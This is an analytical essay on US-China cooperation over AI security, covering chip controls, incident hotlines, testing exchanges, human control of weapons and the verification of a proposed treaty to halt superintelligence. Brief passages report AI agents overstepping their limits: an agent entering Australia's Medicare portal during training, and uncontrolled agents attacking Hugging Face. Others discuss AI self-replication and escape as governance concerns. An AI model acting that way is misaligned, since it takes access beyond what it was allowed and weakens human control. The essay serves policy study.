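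A data center that checks its customers to enforce US restrictions on Chinese companies might also notice a criminal group. But China cannot easily help with the checks, since information about who rents computers in Malaysia would help Washington enforce those restrictions. Chinese companies that hide behind intermediaries to get chips also make it easier for others to hide the same way.

The rule's timing made matters worse. Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Beijing had already threatened countermeasures (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The meeting still went ahead, which suggests that the leaders can briefly keep the two subjects apart. Technical officials may find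 that harder because they need months of steady contact.

American policy is also less consistent than Chinese complaints imply. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale or transfer of 879,868 fairly advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested. According to the Pentagon, some of these companies also had ties to the Chinese military. Bessent said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026)). The same day, Trump said he would not allow data centers "to go into other countries because China will take all of them". Asked about this in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), Bessent said he had not yet discussed it with Trump. Beijing could not be sure which restriction would come next, so it had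 little reason to make concessions in exchange for American restraint.

### Whose criminals?

Some states employ non-state hackers, which undercuts the shared-interest argument's assumption that neither state wants such hackers to succeed. In March 2025, the US Justice Department charged twelve Chinese nationals over hacking campaigns. The defendants included two police officers and employees of a private company, i-Soon. According to the department, Chinese security agencies paid such contractors, who also hacked on their own initiative and sold what they stole. China denies sponsoring hackers and accuses American agencies of attacking Chinese networks. A government that uses contractors will hesitate to deny them good AI tools and will be even more reluctant to hand the contractors over to a rival.

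Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", so states could disagree about whether that includes a contractor who works both for the police and for himself. States also disagree about which groups to list as terrorists. French officials blamed the supermarket attacks on Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which is part of Iran's armed forces. The United States has listed the Guard as a terrorist organization since 2019, but China does not list it. China regards the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, as a terrorist threat, while the United States removed it from one of its terrorist lists in 2020 and said there was no credible evidence that the group still existed.

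The two governments could avoid some of these arguments by listing forbidden acts instead of forbidden people. Xiao suggests voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities, and agreement on which kinds of critical infrastructure deserve protection. An attack on a hospital would then be unacceptable whoever paid the attacker. A state could still deny that it had paid, but it could not claim the attack was legitimate.

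### Countries outside the bargain

A rule that two rich countries made for everyone else would meet resistance. At the Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan warned against letting safety rules become a way of denying technology to other countries, according to Roytburg. Pakistan has experienced this as a country outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose rules it has long complained about. Sun insists that cooperation between China and the United States is not meant to create a "G2", a pair of powers that run the world. But a joint limit on open models would look like the work of a G2 to a country that depends on those models.

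In return for limits on nuclear weapons, the NPT recognizes a right to peaceful nuclear energy and calls for cooperation on it, although developing countries have often found the help disappointing. The AI equivalent could be guaranteed access to hosted models for hospitals, universities and network defenders, with the developer refusing only dangerous requests. But the host can withdraw access at any time, as happened to foreign users of Anthropic's strongest models in June. Countries may therefore prefer an open model with known risks to a safer one that Washington or Beijing can switch off.

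A company in a third country could also undermine the arrangement by publishing an equally dangerous model. The two rivals would then bear the burden of their restrictions without the benefit. American and Chinese companies currently lead by enough that their restraint would still delay non-state actors' access to such models.

### The most likely forms of cooperation

Parallel national rules are the most realistic option, because each government can adopt them for its own reasons and neither has to admit to making a concession. China is already considering limits on exporting AI tools for attacking infrastructure. Its public position also supports the aim. According to Xiao, the chair's statement at China's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July called for cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminals. The United States would have to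 do more, because it would need a new federal law.

Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, is an encouraging but imperfect precedent. In 2019, after repeated American requests, China began controlling all fentanyl-related substances as a class, although this restricted its own chemical industry. Direct shipments of finished fentanyl to the United States fell sharply, but traffickers then bought the precursor chemicals from Chinese suppliers and made the drug in Mexico. A rule against publishing dangerous models could likewise lead criminals to combine a permitted model with separate hacking software, so governments would have to keep updating the rule.

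A common release threshold would go further. The two governments would agree that if a model reached a certain test result, such as completing a realistic attack on a simulated company network without help, its developer must hold back the weights until software makers had fixed the most urgent flaws. This would give each side some of the reassurance that the first version of the example requires. Each country could run its own tests and tell the other only whether a model had reached the threshold, keeping details of its capabilities private. A dishonest result would probably come out after release, when anyone could test the open model, but the model might already have caused harm by then.

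The main problem with the threshold is fairness, since it would mostly affect Chinese developers. China might accept it if the United States agreed in return to duties that mainly affect American companies, such as securing model weights well, checking customers and giving Chinese hospitals and banks access to defensive tools. Washington would probably resist granting that access while it accuses several Chinese companies of theft, so a common threshold is unlikely soon.

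Rival states would need to agree on much less to warn each other about stolen weights. Google's security researchers reported in September that hackers with a range of motives were targeting AI models, including their weights, according to WHDH. If a criminal group stole a model from an American company and began selling it, the US government could send China digital fingerprints of the files so that Chinese hosting companies could find and remove copies. China could do the same after a theft from a Chinese laboratory. Fingerprints would miss altered copies. No government could recall a file that had spread widely, so a warning would be most useful in the first hours.

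Washington would probably not warn Beijing if it suspected Chinese intelligence of the theft, because the warning would reveal to the thief what investigators knew. The arrangement would therefore work best when a gang publishes the weights or offers them for sale, since that looks least like espionage. The Soviet message about South Africa in 1977 had a similar advantage, because it concerned a third party that neither superpower wanted to protect.

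Contacts between US and Chinese police already have a legal basis. The two countries signed an agreement on mutual legal assistance in criminal cases in 2000, and their officials began a high-level dialogue on cybercrime in 2015. They have no extradition treaty, so Chinese authorities would have to prosecute a suspect who is in China. In AI cases, investigators could exchange account records and server addresses, and ask each other to preserve logs before a company deletes them. Cases against extortion gangs that attack both countries would be the easiest to start with.

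Political quarrels can interrupt this work too. In August 2022, China suspended cooperation on drugs and several other criminal matters in protest at Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. It resumed work on drugs only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

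## What other steps need no treaty?

Specialists drew up a longer list of measures well before Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel. In 2023 OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on confidence-building measures for AI, with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Besides hotlines and incident sharing, the proceedings by Shoker and colleagues list:

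- system cards, in which a developer describes a model's intended uses, its limits and its test results
- provenance records and watermarks, which show that AI made an image or a text
- joint red teaming, in which specialists from several organizations try to make a model misbehave
- table-top exercises, in which officials talk through an imaginary crisis
- shared datasets and evaluations, including examples of requests that models should refuse

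Some of these steps are now ordinary practice. Leading American developers publish a system card with almost every major model. Since September 2025, Chinese rules have required visible labels and hidden markers on AI-generated content. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. In November 2024, a group of governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to develop common approaches to testing, but MacCarthy and Schonander point out that it left China out. Most of the measures that spread were ones that a company, a single government or a group of friendly governments could carry out without a rival's cooperation.

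System cards and watermarks are less useful between rivals than within one country. Outsiders struggle to check the claims in a system card, and Shoker and colleagues warn that an adversary may exaggerate or understate what its model can do. Compressing an image can remove some watermarks.

### Exchanging methods for testing models

In a testing exchange, each country would explain how it checks models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before release, without sharing the models. A government could reveal even less by publishing only the minimum standard a system must meet, or by naming the officials who must approve a worrying system. For military systems, Colin Kahl, replying to Sisson, suggests exchanging testing principles and documents on process, "not code".

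The exchange would make each side's claims easier to interpret. If a Chinese company reports that its model failed to break into a network, American officials need to know how many attempts the model made and which tools it used, because a weak test can make a strong model look harmless. The exchange might also reduce the incentive to skimp on safety. Chris Meserole, who helped start the unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University, argues in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) that a country has this incentive if it believes its rival doesn't understand how AI fails.

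What a country can safely share depends on how close the information comes to a working tool.

| What one side shares | What the other side gains | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions, such as what counts as a successful attack | Results it can compare with its own | Very low |
| Procedures, such as the number of attempts and who reviews them | A way to judge how thorough a test was | Low |
| General findings, such as "safeguards weaken in long conversations" | Warning of a flaw its own models may have | Low, if the flaw is already widely known |
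| Exact test questions | The ability to repeat the test | Developers can train a model to pass; biology questions may contain dangerous information |
| Methods for getting a model's best performance | More accurate tests | The same methods make a model more useful to an attacker |
| Prompts that defeat safeguards, or working attack code | Proof that a flaw is real | Anyone who holds them can use them |

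Shoker and colleagues are hopeful that rivals can cooperate on safety research while guarding their research on performance, because the two are separate. This separation holds for definitions and procedures but not for tests of dangerous abilities, since a good test has to draw out the most harmful behavior the model is capable of. American arms export rules also restrict some technical information about weapons, so many laboratories test models only on material that the rules don't cover.

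Specialists disagree about whether the exchange should involve bargaining. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, wants AI talks to produce agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander, who oppose negotiation, favor "parallel" action, a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which each side adopts tests without relying on the other's promise to do the same. This is easier to start, and a dispute over concessions can't end it. But either side could describe an excellent procedure that its own companies ignore.

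In an exchange, China would also probably learn more about how Americans judge their strongest models than Washington would learn about Chinese ones. American officials can already download China's open-weight models and run their own tests, whereas Chinese officials cannot do the same with closed American models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. Washington might still accept this imbalance, because it wants Chinese developers to test more carefully before they publish weights.

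Bessent had expected such an exchange, but neither government has published anything that it received from the other.

### Advance notice of training runs and military systems

Ruhl suggested that the two countries tell each other about major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. The case for giving notice is much stronger for military systems, because the other side could see a hundred armed drones taking off near Taiwan and become alarmed, as it could with a missile launch. A training run happens inside a data center, and nobody would mistake it for an attack.

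Notice of a training run could still reduce surprise. Before a run above an agreed size, a government might tell its rival the start date, expected length and safety precautions, so that the rival heard fewer rumors of a secret advance and had some months to strengthen its defenses. But the notice would reveal the pace of research, and computing power is only a rough guide to what a model will be able to do. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ calculations, but Trump revoked it in January 2025, so Washington might not even know about a run.

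A narrower notice, listing the internet addresses that AI agents use during training and evaluation, might be more useful. The OpenAI model that entered Australia's Medicare portal did so during internal training and evaluation, so the risk to other countries came from giving an agent internet access, whatever the size of the run. A developer could register the addresses, and its government could pass them to the rival government. Foreign network defenders would then recognize a stray agent quickly. They could also use the addresses to study or block the developer's tests, so companies would object.

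Kahl proposes that states give peacetime notice of military exercises that use AI, such as those with drone swarms, and then report the safety lessons. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, in the same exchange with Sisson, also proposes advance notice of deployments. The main obstacle is what Kahl calls a "double-distinguishability problem". The same software may be used in civilian and military networks, and a drone that uses AI looks like one that doesn't, so a state could leave an AI system out of its notices without being detected.

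The two militaries could avoid this by defining the duty in terms of what others can see. A rule might cover any exercise with more than a hundred uncrewed aircraft, whatever software they run. China and the United States could build on their voluntary 2014 memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities. China also gave the Pentagon some warning before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, although it had no launch notification agreement with the United States. Neither country has announced a similar arrangement for AI. At Shenzhen the presidents agreed to draw up an "action plan" for a relationship of strategic stability, according to China's readout as reported in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. A rule on exercises would fit in that plan.

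### Keeping humans in control of weapons

In 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and Bessent says Trump and Xi extended the idea to other military decisions. Outsiders can hardly observe whether a state keeps such a pledge, because a missile flies the same way whether an officer or a program chose its target. The records that would show which one chose it are among the most secret a military holds, and a software update could remove the approval step the day after an inspection.

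Even someone in the command post might not be able to tell. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on a human's order, killing 290 civilians. According to Shoker and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft and later corrected the error, but the crew stayed with the first identification. The commander of a nearby ship had correctly judged that the plane was civilian, but he kept quiet because he thought Aegis had better information.

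In September 1983, by contrast, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite system's report of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Both militaries would have kept a pledge of human control, because each had a person in the decision, but only Petrov doubted the machine.

Specialists describe the human role in three ways. With a human "in the loop", the system waits for approval. With a human "on the loop", it acts unless someone stops it, and with a human "out of the loop", it acts alone. Sun would require one of the first two arrangements for nuclear command and for choosing targets in lethal operations, but allow more autonomy in logistics. He warns that in many systems the human only gives formal approval and has little real chance to intervene. AI may also shape the decision earlier, by filtering the satellite data and ranking the options, so that a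 president with ten minutes to decide chooses among answers that a program selected.

A complete ban on AI in nuclear command would deal with that, but Sun, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, calls it unrealistic and sees possible benefits in some uses. He would break the nuclear decision into steps and look for the dangerous ones. That seems a better use of official talks than a broader pledge, because engineers would know what to build from a rule such as "no AI system may pass on a launch warning until a second type of sensor confirms it", but not from "human control".

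Pledges that nobody can check still have some uses. They give military lawyers and cautious officers a rule to cite when a contractor offers to automate one more step. They also make it harder for a government to blame the machine after an accident, since it has said in advance that a person would be responsible. MacCarthy and Schonander observe that in 2024 each side already wanted to keep humans in control for its own reasons, and that the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. The announcement therefore probably changed little about how either arsenal works. It was valuable because each government told the other that it had not chosen automatic launch, which would be frightening to suspect in a crisis.

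Narrower promises would be easier to discuss afterwards. Kahl proposes a promise that a person must authorize any use of weapons during routine encounters at sea and in the air. At their existing reviews of such encounters, officers from the two countries could ask each other how a drone had behaved. Sun would also invite Britain, France and Russia to adopt the nuclear principle. Russia's agreement would matter most, because Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States in 2022.

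### The 2023 Political Declaration

In February 2023 the United States published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and that November it opened a revised version to other countries. The declaration is not legally binding. States that endorse it agree to review the legality of new systems, have senior officials oversee the riskiest ones, train the people who use them, test the systems throughout their service and make sure that someone can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

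The declaration's first version also called for human control over nuclear weapons. The revised version dropped that passage, perhaps so that more countries would sign. By the end of 2024 nearly 60 countries, most of them American allies and partners, had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not.

The declaration's practices resemble what both governments say they want. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian of Peking University finds China's position papers "not fundamentally at odds" with the American principles. The resemblance makes it easy to miss how loose the wording is on both sides. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which predates the declaration, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can meet that requirement by exercising judgment when launching a weapon, even if no human judges the target it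 picks.

The United States has not publicly withdrawn the declaration but has done little to promote it since Trump returned to office. At an international conference on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 countries endorsed a new set of principles, but the United States and China did not. China has never had much reason to join a text that the United States wrote alone. A short joint statement on testing systems and switching them off would cover much of what is in the declaration without asking China to sign an American document.

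### Promises to spare hospitals and power grids

Under another proposal, each government would promise not to use AI to attack certain civilian systems. Hospitals are a clear case, because attacking one can kill patients and gives the attacker little military advantage. Similar promises already exist for cyberattacks in general. In 2015, a UN group of experts with American and Chinese members agreed that states should not use cyberattacks to intentionally damage critical infrastructure in breach of international law. The laws of war also protect hospitals, though they sometimes allow attacks on power stations that supply an army.

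These promises have produced little confidence. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had got into US energy, water and transport networks and were preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. China denies it. Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai cybersecurity specialist who took part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, says that states end up accusing each other of breaking cyber norms because the norms are so hard to verify (Brookings). Promises about attacks are also hardest to apply to secret access, since hackers can spend years inside a power grid without damaging anything.

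Adding "AI-enabled" to the promise would weaken it. A hospital knows that its systems are down, but it may never learn whether a person or an AI agent broke in, so the attacker could claim that no AI was involved. Kahl's proposed pledge not to use AI to interfere with nuclear command has the same problem. It would be easier to judge whether a state had kept a promise not to interfere with these systems, with or without AI.

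AI raises one new problem because an agent with a broad goal may attack a hospital without being told to. A useful promise would therefore cover how states instruct their agents as well as what the states intend. The International Committee of the Red Cross has been developing a "digital emblem", a machine-readable equivalent of the red cross on an ambulance, and militaries could require their agents to check for it and stop if they find it. However, criminals could use the emblem to find hospitals, and a malfunctioning agent might ignore it. Neither the United States nor China has announced a promise on infrastructure as part of their AI talks.

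### Preventing a crisis or limiting its harm

If a promise fails, the hospital needs other protection. Sisson calls measures that make a crisis less likely "governance" and measures that reduce its consequences "preparedness". She divides a crisis into initiation, action, effect and response. A testing exchange addresses initiation by catching a faulty system before anyone deploys it. Paper records and spare generators limit the effect, and a hotline can calm the response.

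To govern military AI, the two governments need to agree on which possible causes of a crisis to tackle first. The usual method multiplies the probability of an event by the seriousness of its harm, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probability of a military crisis caused by AI. In place of probability, Sisson suggests counting the ways a type of system could cause a crisis and estimating how soon it will be ready for use. The count misses scenarios that nobody has imagined, and estimates of readiness can go out of date quickly.

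Preparedness avoids most of this argument, because a backup generator works regardless of what cut the power. A country can also start preparing without trusting its rival or waiting for it to act. For hospitals and water systems, preparedness is therefore a more dependable investment than a pledge. It offers far less protection against a nuclear exchange, which no backup system could make tolerable, so in that case even a pledge that cannot be verified is worth pursuing.

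### What unofficial dialogues have produced

Many of these ideas come from "track 2" dialogues, in which scholars and former officials meet without speaking for their governments. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao and colleagues. The participants published nothing at first, which let them speak more freely. In the early rounds the two teams exchanged memos on how AI systems fail.

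They also played through crises together. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which an accident could have been either country's fault, so that neither team had to defend itself. At some meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The choice of scenarios also showed which dangers each side feared most.

The most tangible product is a glossary of AI terms, published in August 2024 and since extended to three reports. Dong Ting of Tsinghua says the group discussed phrases such as "meaningful human control" and tried to work out why the two sides understood them differently. The reports could save time for officials who now have to define an "incident".

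Kahl, who led the American team, told the Brookings audience that participants in the dialogue had agreed on human control of nuclear launch before Biden and Xi endorsed it. The dialogue plausibly had some influence on that endorsement. But the United States had already adopted the principle as national policy in 2022, so the dialogue may have helped mainly by showing that Beijing would accept it.

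Xiao Qian, who has taken part since the beginning, says tension between the governments limited what the experts could achieve and new sanctions made meetings harder. Other groups have gone further in their proposals. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, but neither government has adopted that rule.

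## What would a binding regime add, and what stands in its way?

The main complaint of people who want a treaty is that Washington and Beijing could open a hotline, exchange testing methods and keep dangerous model weights from criminals while their companies kept racing to build the most capable AI possible. They fear that the worst disaster would come from a leading developer, because it will be the first to have a system that nobody can control. A hotline warning might come only after such a system had escaped, and rules aimed at terrorists would not bind the company that built it.

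The July attack on Hugging Face supports part of this argument, since no criminal directed the agents. But OpenAI contained them, so the attack is not evidence that a developer could lose control permanently.

Advocates want a treaty, not just stricter national laws, because a country that stops alone may lose its lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. The Center for American Progress reports that Bessent made a similar point in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He was rejecting a pause, whereas treaty advocates conclude that both countries need an agreement each can check.

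The strength of this argument depends on how large the danger is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI comes to outperform humans. They argue that no government would accept such odds from a nuclear plant. But the survey records opinions, and nobody has a way to measure the risk itself.

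Someone who accepts that AI is dangerous may still doubt that a treaty is the right response. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It finds that the book argues far more fully for the danger than for two other claims its policy depends on: that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe, and that governments must adopt one now. Scher and colleagues give two reasons for acting now. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as those who train new ones, and every year of delay leaves more chips to track down.

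### What the proposals would forbid

The most detailed proposal is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit organization. It prohibits artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which is a much narrower sense than the White House gives the word. Because nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce such a system, the draft limits the size of runs:

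| Size of training run, in calculations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site; approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from approved exceptions such as medical technology |
| Above 10²³, when retraining a model that already exists | Banned |

The upper limit is about a sixth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates was used to train Kimi K2.5, so a company could not repeat even that training run. People could keep using existing models. The halt could last for decades, until researchers had a record of solving AI control problems.

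The United States and China would govern the agreement through a council, and a technical body under it would coordinate inspections. Each member would have 120 days to bring every large group of AI chips into declared facilities. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft also bans research that would make AI more capable or cheaper to train. To enforce that ban, officials would interview researchers and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

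A member accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could order an inspection of a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. The penalties would begin with sanctions and end with "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centers. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

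These procedures have a serious weakness. The council acts only by consensus and starts with two members, China and the United States, so either could block an inspection of its own sites or a ruling that it had broken the agreement. The other side would then have only its own intelligence and the threat of force against a nuclear power.

Red lines are a narrower approach that forbids particular uses or behaviors of AI, whatever the size of the model. In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asking governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026. Its examples included AI control of nuclear weapons and AI systems that copy themselves without permission. Under the call, governments would decide the final list, who would inspect, and what would follow a breach. By early December 2026, governments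 had announced no such agreement.

Two American proposals come closer to specifying how a red line might work. The Center for American Progress wants Washington and Beijing to define a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI that would oblige both to slow development. The definition would start narrow and could widen later. Chinese state television had used almost the same phrase in late August, when it called for distinguishing real threats from "merely technological competition".

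The other comes from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who proposed in September that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with an employee's level of access. Checkpoints would apply when a model in training showed specified dangerous abilities, according to an interview with the China technology analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express. Amodei's plan sets out who would check and how, but it is not a treaty. A treaty could add a duty to stop training at the checkpoint and a penalty for continuing.

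Red lines restrict much less than the MIRI draft, but they are not easier to check. An inspector can count chips, whereas testing for a dangerous ability requires access to the model, one of a company's most valuable secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that rules would ideally ban dangerous AI directly, but that this is impossible for now because people understand the dangers too poorly. It uses the size of training runs as a substitute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a limit on computing power two years before the MIRI draft.

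### Why rivals seldom agree to limits

Two rivals that both stopped an arms race would keep the same balance of power for less money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) finds that fear of cheating, the usual explanation for why they don't stop, is incomplete, because a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. But inspectors also see other things, so a workable agreement has to reveal enough for the other side to catch cheating without revealing so much that it can use the information to attack or to win the arms race.

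Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which Washington took as a sign of guilt. The inspectors wanted to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that concealed the weapons programs, but that office also guarded Saddam, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had also placed its people in the inspection teams. Full openness might have prevented the 2003 war, but it could have led to Saddam's death.

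Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships because spies could easily see a ship that took years to build. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain refused partly because they would have shown how few supplies it had.

**A worked example, with invented numbers.** Let *d* be the probability that inspectors catch a violation. A state that cheats gains 10 if they miss it and loses 20 if they catch it, so on average it gains

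10(1 − *d*) − 20*d* = 10 − 30*d*

Cheating is no longer worthwhile once *d* reaches 1/3. But inspections reduce the state's security by 15*d*², because inspectors have to visit more sensitive places to catch more cheating. The state signs only if this loss is no larger than what the deal saves.

If the deal saves 3, 15*d*² can be at most 3, so *d* can be at most about 0.45. Any value between 0.33 and 0.45 satisfies both sides. If the deal saves only 1, *d* can be at most about 0.26. Inspections at that level would not deter cheating, so there is no deal, even though both states would be better off if neither armed.

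| Situation | Lowest *d* that deters cheating | Highest *d* the state accepts | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal saves 3 | 0.33 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Deal saves 1 | 0.33 | 0.26 | No |
| Deal saves 1, but better methods cut the security loss to 6*d*² | 0.33 | 0.41 | Yes |
| Deal saves 3, but undetected cheating gains 40 | 0.67 | 0.45 | No |

The third case resembles the negotiation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realized that it could not accept such inspections itself. The negotiators settled for close inspection of fewer places. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

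The fourth case is closer to how many officials think about AI. If a secret lead in AI would bring lasting military superiority, cheating is very tempting, so inspections have to be strict. Scher and colleagues think this temptation rests on a mistake, because a superintelligence would endanger its builder too. If leaders shared this view, they would see little to gain from cheating and a great benefit in a treaty, so much looser inspections would be enough. Disagreement about whether a treaty is feasible is therefore partly disagreement about how dangerous the technology is.

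Coe and Vaynman do not show that the trade-off explains every failure. They chose three settings, and other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. But the pattern is still important, because the arms races in those settings account for almost 40% of all arming over the past two centuries.

### What inspectors could check

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips in data centers that use a lot of power, and very few companies make the essential parts. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and track it to a declared data center. But China's own chip industry is growing, so it would need the same supervision.

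Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into three tasks: controlling the chips in declared facilities, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to succeed even in the worst case, because governments could cut the power to a facility or halt production at a factory, and they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Their organization, the Existential Risk Observatory, campaigns on the dangers of AI, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate this weakness.

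Epoch AI's public catalog of large data centers covers sites with about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is. Intelligence agencies can presumably locate many more. Yet two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared have no method of finding hidden chips.

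Small sites are the hardest to find. The next table shows the judgments of Scher and colleagues alongside the time each site would need to reach the banned 10²⁴ calculations. The times are scaled from their estimate that 16 H100s would need two years, on the assumption that larger groups of chips work just as efficiently.

| Hidden H100 chips | Chance of finding the site | Time to reach 10²⁴ calculations |
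|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | High | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably high | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Probably low | 4 months |
| 16 | Not covered by monitoring | 2 years |

Satellites may miss sites that use less than 10 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A state that hid 1,000 chips could therefore break the limit in under two weeks. A training run of that size would produce a model no more capable than many that already exist, so the state would breach the treaty long before it could cause a catastrophe. A run a hundred times larger would take those chips more than three years, and someone might reveal it in that time.

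Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out what the chips are being used for. Training usually requires chips to exchange far more data with one another than answering users' questions does, so inspectors could limit the connections between chips and monitor power use. They could also check a declared training run by repeating part of it. The operator would save copies of the model at intervals, and inspectors would pick one interval at random, rerun it on a computer they trust and compare the results.

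### What would stay hidden

Better software lets developers reach the same capability with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, any limit on computing power would soon become useless. A model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, which 16 chips could do in about a week.

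This is why the MIRI draft also restricts research, although its drafters call such a restriction "normally a bad idea". They estimate that the leading companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for officials to know many of them. But a promising new method might need only a handful of researchers and ordinary computers. If AI systems do more of the research, even fewer people will know about it and be able to report it.

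Civilian use makes all of this harder. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that the effect of dual-use technology on arms control depends on whether outsiders can tell civilian from military uses and how deeply the technology is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. AI poses problems on both counts. The same chips can serve a bank and a weapons laboratory on the same day, and an inspector who looks closely enough to tell the difference may see the secrets of both.

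The two countries would face different risks. China would have to list its chips, including any it obtained despite American export controls, which would help Washington close the remaining gaps in those controls. American companies, whose existing models are among the most valuable in the world, would have to let Chinese inspectors examine the code and data for new training runs. Both countries would also move their chips to fewer sites, and each would know where the other's were. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage because it makes the chips easier to disable if a country cheats, but military planners would see the sites as targets.

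Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspector who would report only whether a state was complying, which would limit what its rivals learned. The MIRI draft gives up most of this protection, because its technical body must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to Washington and Beijing. Its drafters believe neither government would rely on anyone else's analysis. They may be right, but the inspected state then has much more to lose from inspection.

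Researchers are now trying to develop something more like the INF factory sensor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programs. If a sealed device could confirm that no banned training was happening and reveal nothing else, a country could accept much stricter checking. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that chip features able to withstand a determined government would take two to five years to develop. They knew of no significant progress in the year after those estimates appeared. Until such features exist, they want inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips.

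### The political obstacles

Good inspections are useless if the two sides don't want a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes this point about nuclear weapons, finding that neither side seems seriously open to an agreement even in principle. An AI agreement faces a similar obstacle. Scher and colleagues admit their plan would give up the American lead, which Bessent considers the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

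China has the opposite worry, that a slowdown would keep it permanently behind. Amodei's essay strengthens that worry because it combines slower development with measures to preserve America's lead, such as blocking chip sales to China. Zhao expects Beijing to judge such a proposal by its effect on competition as well as on safety. Asked about it on 14 September, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman criticized "threat narratives" but took no position on any particular way to slow down.

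Japan's experience suggests that such resentment can wreck a treaty. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of capital ships for every five allowed to the United States and Britain each. Japanese naval officers came to see the ratio as a humiliation, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave. An AI treaty could avoid a written ratio by applying one limit to everyone, but the country with more chips and better models would still benefit most from a freeze.

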